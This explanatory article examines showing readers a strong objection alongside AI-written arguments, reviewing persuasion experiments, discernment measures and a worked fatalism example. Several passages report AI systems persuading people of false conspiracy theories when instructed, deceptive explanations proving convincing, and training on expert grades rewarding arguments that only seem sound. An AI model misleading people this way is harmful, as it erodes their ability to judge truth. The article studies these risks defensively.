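# Pairing AI-generated arguments with the strongest opposing objection

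## The problem with a single persuasive argument, and the proposed remedy

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write an argument for almost any conclusion. A paired objection is a counterargument to one of these AI-generated arguments, shown to the reader alongside it. Showing both is meant to help readers accept fewer bad arguments while still accepting good ones.

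A reader who sees only one side of an argument may miss a strong objection to it. For example, a reader asks a chatbot whether parents owe more to their own children than to other people's, and gets three clear paragraphs arguing that they don't. The chatbot argues that distance makes no moral difference, since a drowning child matters as much abroad as in the next street. It then argues that kinship is just another kind of distance, so parents who favour their own children do wrong. The reader looks for a mistake, doesn't see one, and comes away with a new opinion about ethics. A philosopher in the conversation might have objected that having a child is something people do, and that it creates a commitment, which living nearby does not.

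### Soundness and persuasiveness

An argument is sound when its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them. An unsound argument has a false premise, or a conclusion that does not follow from its premises. Persuasiveness is a fact about readers: how many of them accept the conclusion after reading the argument, and how firmly. (The term for that acceptance is uptake.)

A correct proof in unfamiliar notation may persuade nobody. The argument about parents persuades people if they overlook its second premise, and they easily can, because it is stated in the same even tone as the first premise, which is hard to deny. An unsound argument can also have a true conclusion. Perhaps parents do owe their own children nothing extra, but if kinship is not a kind of distance, the argument above fails to show it.

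*A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026), an essay on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, defends considering who wrote an argument when deciding how seriously to take it. The essay grants that readers are in a way right to assess an argument without regard to its source: "A sound argument is a sound argument." But it holds that knowing a respected colleague worked to find the right words gives a reader better reason to take them seriously than knowing that a language model produced them and a person assented afterwards.

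*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* goes further, arguing that once highly persuasive but not reliably truthful AI arguments are common, people lose some of their justification for any belief they formed through argument. Philosophers call this undercutting defeat. Someone who learns that a thermometer is faulty gains no new evidence about the temperature, but can no longer treat the reading as evidence. Similarly, the feeling of being convinced would no longer be evidence for a conclusion if a machine could produce that feeling equally well for either side.

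### How well AI persuades, and of what

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100, chatted for a median of 14 minutes with an AI or a human who argued for it, and rated it again. The humans included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues, done about eight hours of paid preparation and stood to win up to £1,000. They moved people 8.3 points further than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems moved people 4.6 points further still. Forty-three of the debaters later spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool built around the AI that beat them, but they still trailed by 4.1 points.

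The AI's advantage probably comes from how much it says. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to messages of human length at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The restricted AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, and the unrestricted one made about 37. Across the different groups of persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants seemed mostly unable to tell accurate claims from false ones. Their sense that a partner had "lied or made things up" barely correlated (0.05) with the share of that partner's claims that were false.

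The effects faded, however. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The advantage from volume also may not carry over to philosophical arguments, which contain few claims that anyone could look up. But readers of these arguments plausibly still meet steps faster than they can check them.

AI's persuasive power is worrying partly because it may work as well for falsehoods as for truths. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked with a model instructed to argue for or against it. (Automated fact-checking rated 91% of the theories false.) The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without its safeguards. Belief rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when the model argued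 for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it, and the difference in size was well within what chance could produce. Ordinary GPT-4o, with its safeguards in place, had about the same effects.

The truth can have an advantage if the developer builds one in. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points away from it, while 7% of those who heard the case for it moved that far toward it. Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut its pro-conspiracy effect to 4.6 points and left its debunking effect at 11.0. GPT-5.2 mostly declined to argue for conspiracies. But Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 moved people by 16 to 25 points on average in whichever direction they were told to argue.

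The result most relevant to philosophy is that models misled people with facts. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, Costello and colleagues found that belief in the conspiracy still rose, by 10.7 and 11.5 points in the first two experiments and by 5.1 in the experiment with the accuracy instruction. They distinguish the local truth of each claim from the global truth of the conclusion. In logical terms, most of the premises were true but the conclusion did not follow, and checking facts one at a time will not reveal the faulty inference.

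In those experiments the AI was trying to win. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, studied the milder case of a chatbot that merely answers a question and says why. Their 308 participants each answered eight factual questions with help from a fictitious assistant called Theta, which was right half the time. Its explanations came from ChatGPT, which the researchers had asked to explain why a given answer, right or wrong, was correct. Without links to sources, adding an explanation raised agreement with correct answers from 67.2% to 78.2%, and agreement with incorrect answers from 78.2% to 82.8%. (Wrong answers started out ahead because Kim and colleagues had picked questions that most people get wrong.)

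Over-reliance is accepting AI output when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. The explanations reduced under-reliance but increased over-reliance. On the raw figures the gain was larger than the loss, so it would be too strong to call explanations harmful overall. But when the AI's answer was wrong, readers did worse with an explanation than with the answer alone.

### Training on approval

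Michael Dickens, a writer on AI risk, worries that an AI could mislead people without anyone intending it. Suppose developers build an AI that is far more capable than humans and is aligned, meaning it tries to do what is good for them. It could still be wrong about ethics. If it were also extremely persuasive, people might adopt its errors and use them to shape a future they could not later undo.

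The worry has force because a developer would probably train an AI to be good at philosophy by having it write arguments and asking professional philosophers to grade them. Moral philosophy has no clean test of correctness to use instead (see the section on philosophical arguments). Training then reinforces whatever earned high grades, and philosophers give high grades to arguments that seem right to them. This means training also rewards arguments that seem right but aren't, and the more thoroughly the developer trains the AI, the more of these arguments it will find.

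How bad this gets depends on how closely expert approval tracks soundness. If philosophers seldom fall for unsound arguments, training on their grades could improve the arguments a good deal before the flaws outweighed the gains. It is fairly clear that AI can already earn their approval. *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?* (2025) reports blind ratings in which AI-written philosophical texts averaged 2.85 in 2023, against 3.45 for texts by people. By the end of the study, the AI texts led on coherence (4.7 to 3.9), philosophical depth (4.1 to 3.7), and originality (3.8 to 3.6). These scores could mean that AI philosophy has become good or that it has become good at pleasing raters, and a training process that used only the scores could not distinguish the two.

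Dickens considers having an AI prove its conclusions, but only some philosophical questions allow for proofs. Dickens also considers having a developer penalise an AI whenever people approve of a provably wrong argument, in the hope of making it good at being right and bad at persuading, but doubts that this would work.

### The paired objection

A paired objection does not fix the training problem, but it changes what the reader sees. Because it is a counterargument, it gives the reader a reason to assess. It appears together with the argument, so the reader does not have to think to ask for it. This matters because readers may not check an answer even when they easily can. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source link, although those who did caught more of Theta's wrong answers. The objection must also target one of the argument's premises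 or the step from premises to conclusion. Against the argument about parents, "kinship involves a commitment and distance does not" qualifies. "Most people believe in special duties to their children" does not, because it bears on the conclusion without identifying which step fails.

Several familiar safeguards look similar:

- A disclaimer ("AI can make mistakes") applies equally to every argument, so it cannot help anyone sort them. It may not even make readers warier. Gallegos and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated arguments are persuasive, even when labeled*, showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policy, and labelling a message as AI-written did not make it less persuasive.
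- A confidence score does differ from one argument to the next, but a reader who sees "70%" learns nothing about where the weak point is, and can only trust the number or not.
- A list of expert opinions offers testimony. The reader who follows it defers to the experts, which may be wise, but the argument itself goes unexamined.
- A critic that labels fallacies comes closest, since it points at a particular step. But "false analogy" is only a verdict until someone explains why the analogy fails. With the explanation, the label turns into a paired objection.

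A similar remedy is already in wide use. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 system prompts* (2026), the instructions Claude receives before each conversation, require it to end persuasive content with opposing perspectives or empirical disputes, "even for positions it agrees with". For judgments about politicians and parties, Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) calls for a few sentences giving the strongest arguments on the other side. Both rules give readers a second view without their asking, but neither requires that view to address the argument they have just read.

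*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026), a collection for testing how well AI models judge critiques of arguments, acknowledges that such work assumes that giving people arguments helps them decide. This assumption has some indirect support, because people react to flaws they can see. Three of the twelve explanations that Kim and colleagues used for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million out of 430 million. Participants agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time otherwise. An earlier experiment on news headlines, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), likewise found that people were more willing to reject a deceptive explanation of a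 false headline when the explanation did not logically support its verdict.

The evidence on moral advice is more mixed. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) presented an AI's recommendations on everyday dilemmas with good reasons, absurd reasons or no reasons. Good reasons persuaded people no more than no reasons did, though absurd reasons may have persuaded them less. People reading such advice seem to accept it as good enough unless something looks clearly wrong.

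In all three experiments, the flaw was easy to see. The flaws that matter in philosophy are usually harder to see, and a paired objection is meant to help readers notice them. Costello and colleagues came closest to testing this directly when they followed their pro-conspiracy conversations with a second AI conversation that rebutted the specific falsehoods of the first. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. But the researchers also told participants that the AI had misled them, so we can't tell how much of the drop the rebuttals alone would have produced.

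An objection can make even a sound argument look flawed. A good paired objection should increase discernment, the difference between a reader's acceptance of sound arguments and their acceptance of unsound ones. A bad one may only produce general discounting, in which readers accept fewer arguments, both sound and unsound, without getting better at telling them apart.

### What a designer has to decide

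The definition leaves a good deal open, and the choices interact.

- **Who writes the objection.** It could be the model that wrote the argument, a second model or a person. One option is a devil's advocate, a person or AI with the job of arguing against a proposal whatever it believes. Researchers have also compared debate, in which two AIs argue for opposing answers before a judge, with consultancy, in which one AI argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong.
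- **Whether the original argument gets a reply.** Persuasion researchers call a message that gives only its own case one-sided. A refutational two-sided message states opposing arguments and rebuts them; a non-refutational one states them and leaves them standing.
- **Where the objection stands.** It can come before the argument, after it, alongside it, or next to the very premise it attacks.
- **When it appears.** The reader might see it with every argument, only with those that look risky, or only after forming a first judgment.
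- **What the reader must do with it.** Reading may be enough. A stricter design would have the reader say which premise the objection denies, or write an answer to it before giving a verdict.

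## Setting the goal: rejecting unsound arguments without rejecting sound ones

An objection is worth showing only if it helps readers tell sound arguments from unsound ones. Readers could avoid being misled by unsound arguments simply by rejecting every argument, but then they would learn nothing from the sound ones.

### Why surviving an objection is evidence

Suppose a skilled arguer convinces readers 90% of the time when its thesis is true and 80% of the time when its thesis is false. A reader who starts out thinking the thesis 50% likely reads the argument and finds it convincing. How far that should move the reader depends on how much more often this happens with true theses than with false ones. Statisticians call this number the likelihood ratio, and here it is 0.90 / 0.80, or 1.125. Bayes' rule multiplies the reader's odds by it:

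new odds = old odds × (rate for true theses / rate for false theses)

Even odds become 1.125 to 1, a probability of about 53%. The reader feels convinced but has learned almost nothing.

Now suppose that every argument faces the best available objection, and that an argument survives if the reader still finds it convincing after weighing that objection. If arguments for true theses survive 60% of the time and arguments for false theses survive 20% of the time, the ratio is 3, so a reader who starts out 50% confident in a thesis should rise to 75% when the argument for it survives. If the argument fails, the reader should drop to about 33%, because arguments for true theses fail 40% of the time and arguments for false ones fail 80% of the time.

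All of this comes from the gap between the two survival rates. If arguments for true and false theses survive equally often, whether 20% or 60% of the time, the ratio is 1 and the reader stays at 50%. The rates could be equal because the objections are too weak to defeat any argument, or because the objector is so skilled that it can make any argument look flawed.

There is decent reason to expect that readers who see the objection will reject unsound arguments more often than sound ones. An objection to an unsound argument can point to a real fault, while an objection that claims to refute a sound argument must contain a mistake, which an attentive reader may catch. But an AI that can make false theses convincing may also be able to make mistaken objections convincing, so the size of the difference needs to be measured.

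The rates above are invented. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports real ones from a quiz in which people chose between two answers while a persuader argued for the right one or the wrong one. People chose the answer Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for 88.6% of the time when it was right and 45.7% of the time when it was wrong. That ratio of about 1.9 would move a 50% prior to 66%. For human persuaders with money at stake, the rates were 85.1% and 35.4%, which would move it to 71%. But people who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right, so agreeing with an answer after Claude had argued for it was slightly weaker evidence for that answer than picking it unaided.

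The ratio seems to be worse when people know less. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had OpenAI's GPT-4.5 argue against people's answers to questions about science, logic and probability. In first conversations, which covered questions people had felt sure of, the model persuaded them 84% of the time when it was right and 57% of the time when it was wrong. On the questions they had felt least sure of, the first experiment's rates were 76% and 82%, a difference that chance could easily produce, so being convinced was no evidence that the model was right. Someone new to a philosophical question is probably closer to this second situation.

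These ratios are about theses, but an objection tests an argument, and an unsound argument can have a true thesis. The rest of this section therefore counts arguments.

### Discernment and general discounting

In a hypothetical test, an AI writes 100 arguments, 50 sound and 50 unsound, and readers accept or reject each one. They judge the arguments first without objections, then under two designs for showing objections. A judgment is correct if the reader accepts a sound argument or rejects an unsound one.

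| | Sound arguments accepted (of 50) | Unsound arguments accepted (of 50) | Correct judgments (of 100) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument alone | 40 | 35 | 55 | 0.32 |
| Design A | 37 | 20 | 67 | 0.90 |
| Design B | 25 | 20 | 55 | 0.25 |

Both designs cut the number of unsound arguments that readers accept from 35 to 20, so a researcher who tested only unsound arguments would call them equally good. But Design A leads readers to reject 3 more sound arguments, while Design B leads them to reject 15 more. Design B produces general discounting, and readers make as many mistakes as before, because the 15 sound arguments they now reject offset the 15 unsound ones they no longer accept.

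Discernment, the gap between the two acceptance rates, rises from 10 percentage points with the argument alone to 34 under Design A, but stays at 10 under Design B.

The last column gives another measure of the same ability. Each argument strikes a reader as more or less convincing, and sound arguments tend to seem more convincing than unsound ones, with a lot of overlap. d′ (read "d-prime") is the distance between the average sound argument and the average unsound one, measured in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread. At zero, readers can't tell the two groups apart. To compute it, one converts each acceptance rate into a position on a bell curve and subtracts. With the argument alone, 80% becomes 0.84 and 70% becomes 0.52, so d′ is 0.32. (Design B scores slightly lower, despite the same 10-point gap, because ten points near the middle of a bell curve cover less distance than ten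 points further out.)

A companion measure, c, describes how convincing an argument must seem before the reader accepts it. It equals minus half the sum of the same two positions, and higher values mean a stricter reader. Its value is −0.68 for the argument alone, −0.20 for Design A and 0.13 for Design B. Both designs make readers stricter, but only Design A also makes them better at telling sound arguments from unsound ones.

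General discounting happens in practice. In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024), 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong saw either no intervention or social media posts containing fact-checks, media literacy tips or news coverage of misinformation, then rated the accuracy of true and false claims. Among Americans, fact-checks that stressed who had made a false claim improved discernment, lowering ratings of false claims by 0.35 on a four-point scale, but they also lowered ratings of true claims by 0.11. News coverage that gave no sense of how rare misinformation is lowered ratings of false claims by 0.14 and of true claims by 0.13, which almost exactly matches Design B. In Poland, the same kind of coverage made discernment worse.

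A similar dispute concerns Bad News, a game meant to inoculate players against misinformation. *Re-examining the bad news game* recounts how Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed the existing experiments and found that, in all but two, the game had made people more sceptical without making them better at telling true news from false. However, the American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, cites a newer meta-analysis in which inoculation improved discernment overall. The statement also suggests that some of the apparent scepticism may come from how researchers design these studies.

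The same discernment score can reflect different kinds of error. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, give the example of one group that accepts 50% of true news and 20% of false news, and another that accepts 80% and 50%. Discernment, the difference between the two rates, is 30 points in both groups, but the first rejects half the true news while the second accepts half the false news. Reports on a paired objection should therefore give the acceptance rates for both sound and unsound arguments alongside the discernment score.

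### The break-even point

The table was calculated for a case in which half of the AI's arguments were sound. If nearly all of them were, even Design A would do harm, because there would be few unsound arguments to stop and many sound ones that could be wrongly rejected.

Let s be the share of the AI's arguments that are sound. Design A lowers acceptance of sound arguments from 80% to 74%, so it adds 0.06s mistakes per argument. It lowers acceptance of unsound arguments from 70% to 40%, so it prevents 0.30(1 − s). The two cancel out when

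0.06s = 0.30(1 − s), which gives s = 0.30 / 0.36, or about 83%.

Design A helps when fewer than 83% of the AI's arguments are sound. With 50 sound arguments in 100, it prevents 15 mistakes and adds 3, for the net gain of 12 shown in the table. With 90 sound arguments in 100, it prevents 3 mistakes and adds 5.4.

For Design B, the break-even point is 50%. Below that, most of the arguments are unsound, so general discounting does reduce mistakes. Gawronski, Nahon and Ng make a related point about false news in *A Signal-Detection Framework for Misinformation Interventions*. If people accept too much of everything, an intervention can work without improving their ability to tell true from false. But writing an objection to every argument is a lot of work just to make readers stricter. Telling them that most of the arguments are unsound might do as well.

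The calculation so far treats the two errors as equally bad. Suppose instead that accepting an unsound argument is k times as costly as rejecting a sound one. Design A then helps while 0.06s is less than 0.30k(1 − s), or

s < 0.30k / (0.06 + 0.30k).

If accepting an unsound argument is three times as bad as rejecting a sound one (k = 3), the break-even rises to about 94%. If it is a third as bad (k = 1/3), the break-even falls to about 63%. A high k suits irreversible decisions, such as the one Dickens worries about, shaping the future around an AI's moral mistake. A low k might suit an argument that some common practice is seriously wrong, because rejecting the argument if it is sound lets the practice continue.

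Reasonable people will choose different values of k. Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023), in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, want researchers to state how they weigh the two kinds of error before they run the experiment. Otherwise, researchers could pick whichever weights make their intervention look good.

An objection that helps with one model may do harm with one whose arguments are more often sound. If 95% of a model's arguments were sound, an objection that stopped unsound arguments as well as Design A's would do more harm than good once it lowered acceptance of sound ones by more than 1.6 percentage points. Design A lowers it by 6. The same arithmetic applies to news. Acerbi, Altay and Mercier simulated people reading a mix of reliable news and misinformation. Digital Content Next's *getting consumers to trust quality information is critical* (2022)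 reports that even when 10% of the news was misinformation, raising acceptance of reliable news by 3 points did more good than ending acceptance of misinformation altogether.

All this assumes that acceptance rates stay the same as the AI changes, and they may not. Readers who learn that a model is usually right might start to shrug off its objectors. The share of sound arguments is also hard to estimate in philosophy, where experts disagree about which arguments are sound. (The section on experiments that show readers the case for and against computes a break-even from real data.)

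### What a fair test needs

A test of paired objections should include both sound and unsound arguments, for the reason the table shows. It should also randomly assign readers to at least four groups:

- **No objection.** Readers see the argument alone.
- **Strong objection.** Readers see the argument with the best objection the system can produce.
- **Weak objection.** Readers see the argument with an objection that misses the point or attacks something the argument doesn't need.
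- **Neutral text.** Readers see the argument with a passage of the same length that takes no side, such as some history of the question.

Comparing the strong objection with no objection measures the total effect but doesn't explain it. The neutral passage controls for the effects of extra text, which makes people read for longer and may dilute the argument. The weak objection controls for the effect of seeing any disagreement at all. If it works as well as the strong one, readers are reacting to the fact that somebody objected, and the effort spent finding the best objection is wasted.

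The researchers have to know which arguments are flawed, and where. One method is to take a sound argument and break a single step, so that each unsound argument has a sound counterpart on the same subject. (The section on philosophical arguments discusses planted flaws.) The same procedure must then produce objections to both. If the researchers wrote strong objections to the unsound arguments and half-hearted ones to the sound arguments, readers could score well just by noticing which objections were strong. A deployed system could not provide that clue, because it would have no labels showing which arguments were sound.

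Researchers should also record what readers believe about the conclusion before and after reading, separately from their verdict on the argument. A reader may decide that an argument fails and still become more inclined to believe its conclusion. The measurement before reading also helps researchers check for a bias that Gawronski and colleagues describe, in which people apply a lower standard to claims that fit what they already think. An objection might make this bias worse by giving readers an excuse to dismiss arguments they dislike. To detect that, the test needs both sound and unsound arguments for and against each reader's opinions.

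Finally, the researchers should survey participants again later. When Hoes and colleagues did this with their American participants after a week, both the lower belief in false claims and the added doubt about true ones had disappeared. An objection that helps only during the survey might still be useful to someone making an immediate decision, but it wouldn't do much to improve anyone's long-term views.

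### An early model, and what later work adds

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) describes an experiment with several of these features, although none of its interventions was an objection. Each of the 400 participants answered two hard logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam, and estimated how many beans or sweets were in two photographed jars. They answered alone, read advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. On the LSAT questions, the advice was right about half the time.

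A control group saw plain advice with a few sentences of explanation. A second group saw the same advice followed by a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information". For a third group, the researchers highlighted in red the words that the model had assigned a low probability. A fourth group got an argument that supported the answer without stating it, so they had to work it out.

The table shows how often people switched to the AI's LSAT answer when it differed from their own.

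| | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| Answer left unstated | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

All three interventions reduced over-reliance. Highlighting and the unstated answer also seem to have made people less likely to follow good advice, though those drops could be due to chance. The disclaimer did best and was the only one to significantly improve Bo and colleagues' main measure, the rate of following good advice divided by the rate of following bad advice.

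This result counts against the idea that a disclaimer can't help anyone sort arguments because it applies to all of them equally. The disclaimer may have prompted people to check the advice, and a careful reader can check an LSAT answer by rereading the question. The result may also have been due to chance. Bo and colleagues made twelve such comparisons across the two tasks, without correcting for the number of tests, and only this one reached significance. Either way, if a test of paired objections lacks a weak-objection group and a neutral-text group, researchers could credit the objection with an effect that a single sentence would have had.

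The jar experiment produced something close to Design B. When the researchers cut the last step of the calculation from GPT-4o's advice, the share of people who moved at all towards helpful advice fell from 91% to 67%, and the share who moved towards unhelpful advice fell from 85% to 57%. d′ fell from about 0.30 to 0.26. People had to do some arithmetic to find out what the advice was, and many seem not to have done it. An objection that takes work to understand could have the same effect.

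The experiment used only two LSAT questions, so its results may depend heavily on those questions, and it had no follow-up. Participants first answered alone, which probably made them more careful than a chatbot user would be. Bo and colleagues also warn of alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore a warning they see constantly.

Later experiments fill some of these gaps. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, measured where people set the bar separately from how well they sorted. Their 290 participants judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme, some with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Accuracy was about the same with and without help. But an AI recommendation lowered c by 0.19, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34, so people accepted themes on weaker evidence. Participants who knew more about the task sorted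 better but did not set the bar differently. If an AI's argument lowers the bar in the same way, an objection might only raise it back to where it was. That could be useful, but researchers who measured only accuracy would miss it.

Jones and colleagues show why the researchers shouldn't reveal the right answers during the test. In their first experiment, participants learned after each conversation whether they had ended up with the right answer. An assistant that had been wrong four times in a row then persuaded 61% of them, compared with 95% for one that had always been right. In the second experiment, without this feedback, the figures were 89% and 90%. Feedback teaches people how far to trust the AI, which would mask any effect of the objections, and readers of philosophy rarely get such feedback anyway.

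The effect of an objection may also change as readers get used to seeing objections. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that assist people and found that only 51 dealt with the effects of repeated exposure. They propose giving some people the assistance throughout and others none, while the rest start or stop at different points. In a trial of paired objections, the readers who start late would show whether the first objection affects readers more than the fiftieth. Those who stop would show whether readers have learned to look for objections themselves or have come to depend on being given them.

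## Writing the objection: how to find the strongest one

An AI model can produce a dozen objections to almost any argument within seconds. The hard part is choosing the strongest, and that choice depends on what "strongest" means.

### Four meanings of "strongest"

The strongest objection could be the one that would do the most damage if it were true, the one most likely to be true, the one readers find most convincing, or the one specialists favour. These can be different objections. Take an old argument for fatalism, the view that nobody can do anything except what they actually do: "If it is true now that I will drink tea tomorrow, I must drink tea tomorrow." Here are three replies:

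- People feel free when they choose what to drink.
- Statements about tomorrow are neither true nor false yet.
- It must be the case that *if* the statement is true, I will drink tea. It doesn't follow that I must drink tea.

The reply about feeling free is the most likely to be true, since hardly anyone denies the feeling, and it would probably convince the most readers at first glance. The reply about tomorrow's statements would do the most damage if it were true, because it would remove the starting premise of any argument for fatalism from truths about the future. Specialists tend to prefer the reply about "must", at least against this simple version of the argument. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foreknowledge and Free Will* treats the confusion over "must" as the source of the whole problem, and adds that the medieval philosopher Maimonides and hundreds of others missed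 it.

None of the four standards alone is enough to help readers reject unsound arguments and keep sound ones. A true objection may not affect the argument. "All the premises are false" would be devastating if true, but it rarely is. An objector that aims only to convince will try to persuade readers that sound arguments fail too, so readers will probably discount sound and unsound arguments alike. Specialists' opinions are more reliable, but they concern arguments the specialists have read, and an AI's argument may be new or may differ from the published version at the step that matters.

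The reader needs to know how much of the argument the objection refutes, which depends on both how much damage the objection would do if it were true and how true it is. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, by Emery Cooper, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues, collects 951 critiques of argumentative texts, on subjects from ethics to voting systems, and rates each critique from 0 to 1 on several scales. Centrality is how much of the argument would fall if the claims the critique attacks were false. Strength is how far the critique succeeds in refuting those claims. Multiplying the two gives the share of the argument that the critique refutes.

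Suppose an argument gives two independent reasons for a conclusion. Each has a 50% chance of being right, and either would be enough to establish the conclusion, so the conclusion has a 75% chance of being true. Refuting one reason lowers that by a third, to 50%, so an objection to that reason has a centrality of about 1/3. If the objection only half succeeds, its strength is 1/2, and it refutes about a sixth of the argument.

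One critique in the collection disputes the claim that approval voting, in which people can vote for any number of candidates, frees voters from thinking strategically. It describes a voter who likes two candidates almost equally but does better by voting for only one. Four raters gave the critique at least 0.96 for correctness but between 0.27 and 0.35 overall. The critique is right, but most of the case for approval voting still holds.

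Under the scoring rules, head counts such as "most philosophers think dualism is false" earn an objection no credit for strength. Specialists' preferences are still a useful check, because a system that ranks first an objection specialists answered long ago has probably chosen badly. Readers' reactions matter less, but when two objections refute about as much, the clearer one is the better choice because more readers can follow it.

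By this standard, even the best objection to a sound argument should score low. This could help readers, because a weak best objection is evidence for the argument if the system searches equally hard every time and isn't told which arguments are sound. It wouldn't be evidence if researchers wrote strong objections to unsound arguments and half-hearted ones to sound arguments, which the previous section warned against.

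### A procedure, worked on the tea argument

Fatalism is a good test case because most people are sure the arguments for it fail but can't easily say where. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says these arguments are interesting at least as much for how their conclusion can be avoided as for whether it is true.

The system begins by restating the argument as numbered lines:

1. It is true now that I will drink tea tomorrow.
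2. Necessarily, if it is true now that I will drink tea tomorrow, then I will drink tea tomorrow.
3. So, necessarily, I will drink tea tomorrow.

Restating the argument helps because everyday English hides its structure. "If it is true, I must drink tea" could just mean line 2, which is trivially correct. It could also mean that the truth of the statement takes away the drinker's choice, which is what the fatalist needs.

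Next, the system looks for objections to each premise, to the inference and to the conclusion. It can object to line 1 that statements about tomorrow aren't true yet. There is no sensible objection to line 2, and the system should be free to leave that space empty. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) takes this approach, prompting a model to attack a claim only if it finds an attack valid and convincing, and to return "N/A" otherwise. It then uses a separate prompt to rate how compelling each attack is.

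The system can object to the step to line 3 by making the point about "must". It can also object to the conclusion by saying that people feel free, or that the drinker could have coffee instead. An objection to the conclusion doesn't identify the faulty step, so it can't serve as the paired objection. But if the conclusion is false, some step must be faulty, which is a reason to search the earlier lines again.

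The system then discards objections that attack a different claim. For example, "Nobody has shown that brain events have prior causes" is an objection to causal determinism, the thesis that earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything people do, but the tea argument doesn't mention causes. Other mismatches are harder to spot. Cooper and colleagues describe an argument that AI agents able to remember everything are *potentially* dangerous. A critic correctly replies that a perfect memory doesn't *necessarily* make an agent dangerous, and describes a harmless one, but this barely weakens the argument.

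The next step is to rank the objections. The objection to line 1 has full centrality, because the argument fails without that line. But it conflicts with ordinary practice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people routinely treat statements about the future as true. Buyers of lottery tickets assume that someone will draw a winning ticket on the advertised date, and if the organisers never meant to draw one, the buyers could rightly accuse them of lying. The objector would also have to give up the principle that every statement is either true or false, and so adopt a much more complicated logic.

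The objection to the inference has full centrality too, and costs nothing. It turns on where the necessity sits:

line 2: necessarily (if T, then D)

what line 3 needs: if T, then necessarily D

Here T is "it is true now that I will drink tea tomorrow" and D is "I will drink tea tomorrow". Line 2 means that T is never true without D. It doesn't follow that D had to happen, because T might have been false. If the drinker had been going to choose coffee, a different statement would have been true all along. Swartz (1993) gives a parallel case in which Paul has one daughter and two sons. Anyone with one daughter and two sons necessarily has at least one son, but it is not a necessary truth that Paul has a son, because he might have had only daughters or no children. Philosophers call this mistake a modal fallacy, where "modal" means "concerning necessity and possibility".

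A separate model or a person then takes the fatalist's side and tries to beat the winning objection. Here the attempt gets somewhere, because the fatalist can repair the argument:

1. I have no choice about the fact that it was true yesterday that I would drink tea tomorrow.
2. Necessarily, if that was true yesterday, I will drink tea tomorrow.
3. So I have no choice about drinking tea tomorrow.

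The lack of choice is now in line 1 and carries through to line 3, so pointing out a confusion over "must" no longer works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foreknowledge and Free Will* sets out a related argument about infallible foreknowledge and reports a consensus that it, or something close to it, is valid, so its critics have to find a false premise. *From modal fallacies to a new argument for fatalism* argues that a plausible principle about what is actual can answer a charge of modal fallacy, and uses that principle to build a new argument for fatalism. A critic of the repaired tea argument might attack line 1, because yesterday's truth about tomorrow's tea seems to depend on what the drinker does tomorrow, whereas yesterday's rain does not.

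The repair doesn't rescue the argument the reader saw, so the objection stands. But the system should word the objection as a refutation of that argument, not of fatalism in general.

Finally, the system checks the objection's facts, since a false claim misleads readers as badly in an objection as in an argument. The point about "must" rests on logic alone, so there is little to check except any names and quotations the model has added.

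A reader who sees this objection can find the faulty step, test the point on Paul's sons, and recognise the same mistake elsewhere, such as in the claim that if a man's wife knows he will choose tea, he must choose it. The reader may also notice that free will is still an open question, because an argument can fail even if its conclusion is true.

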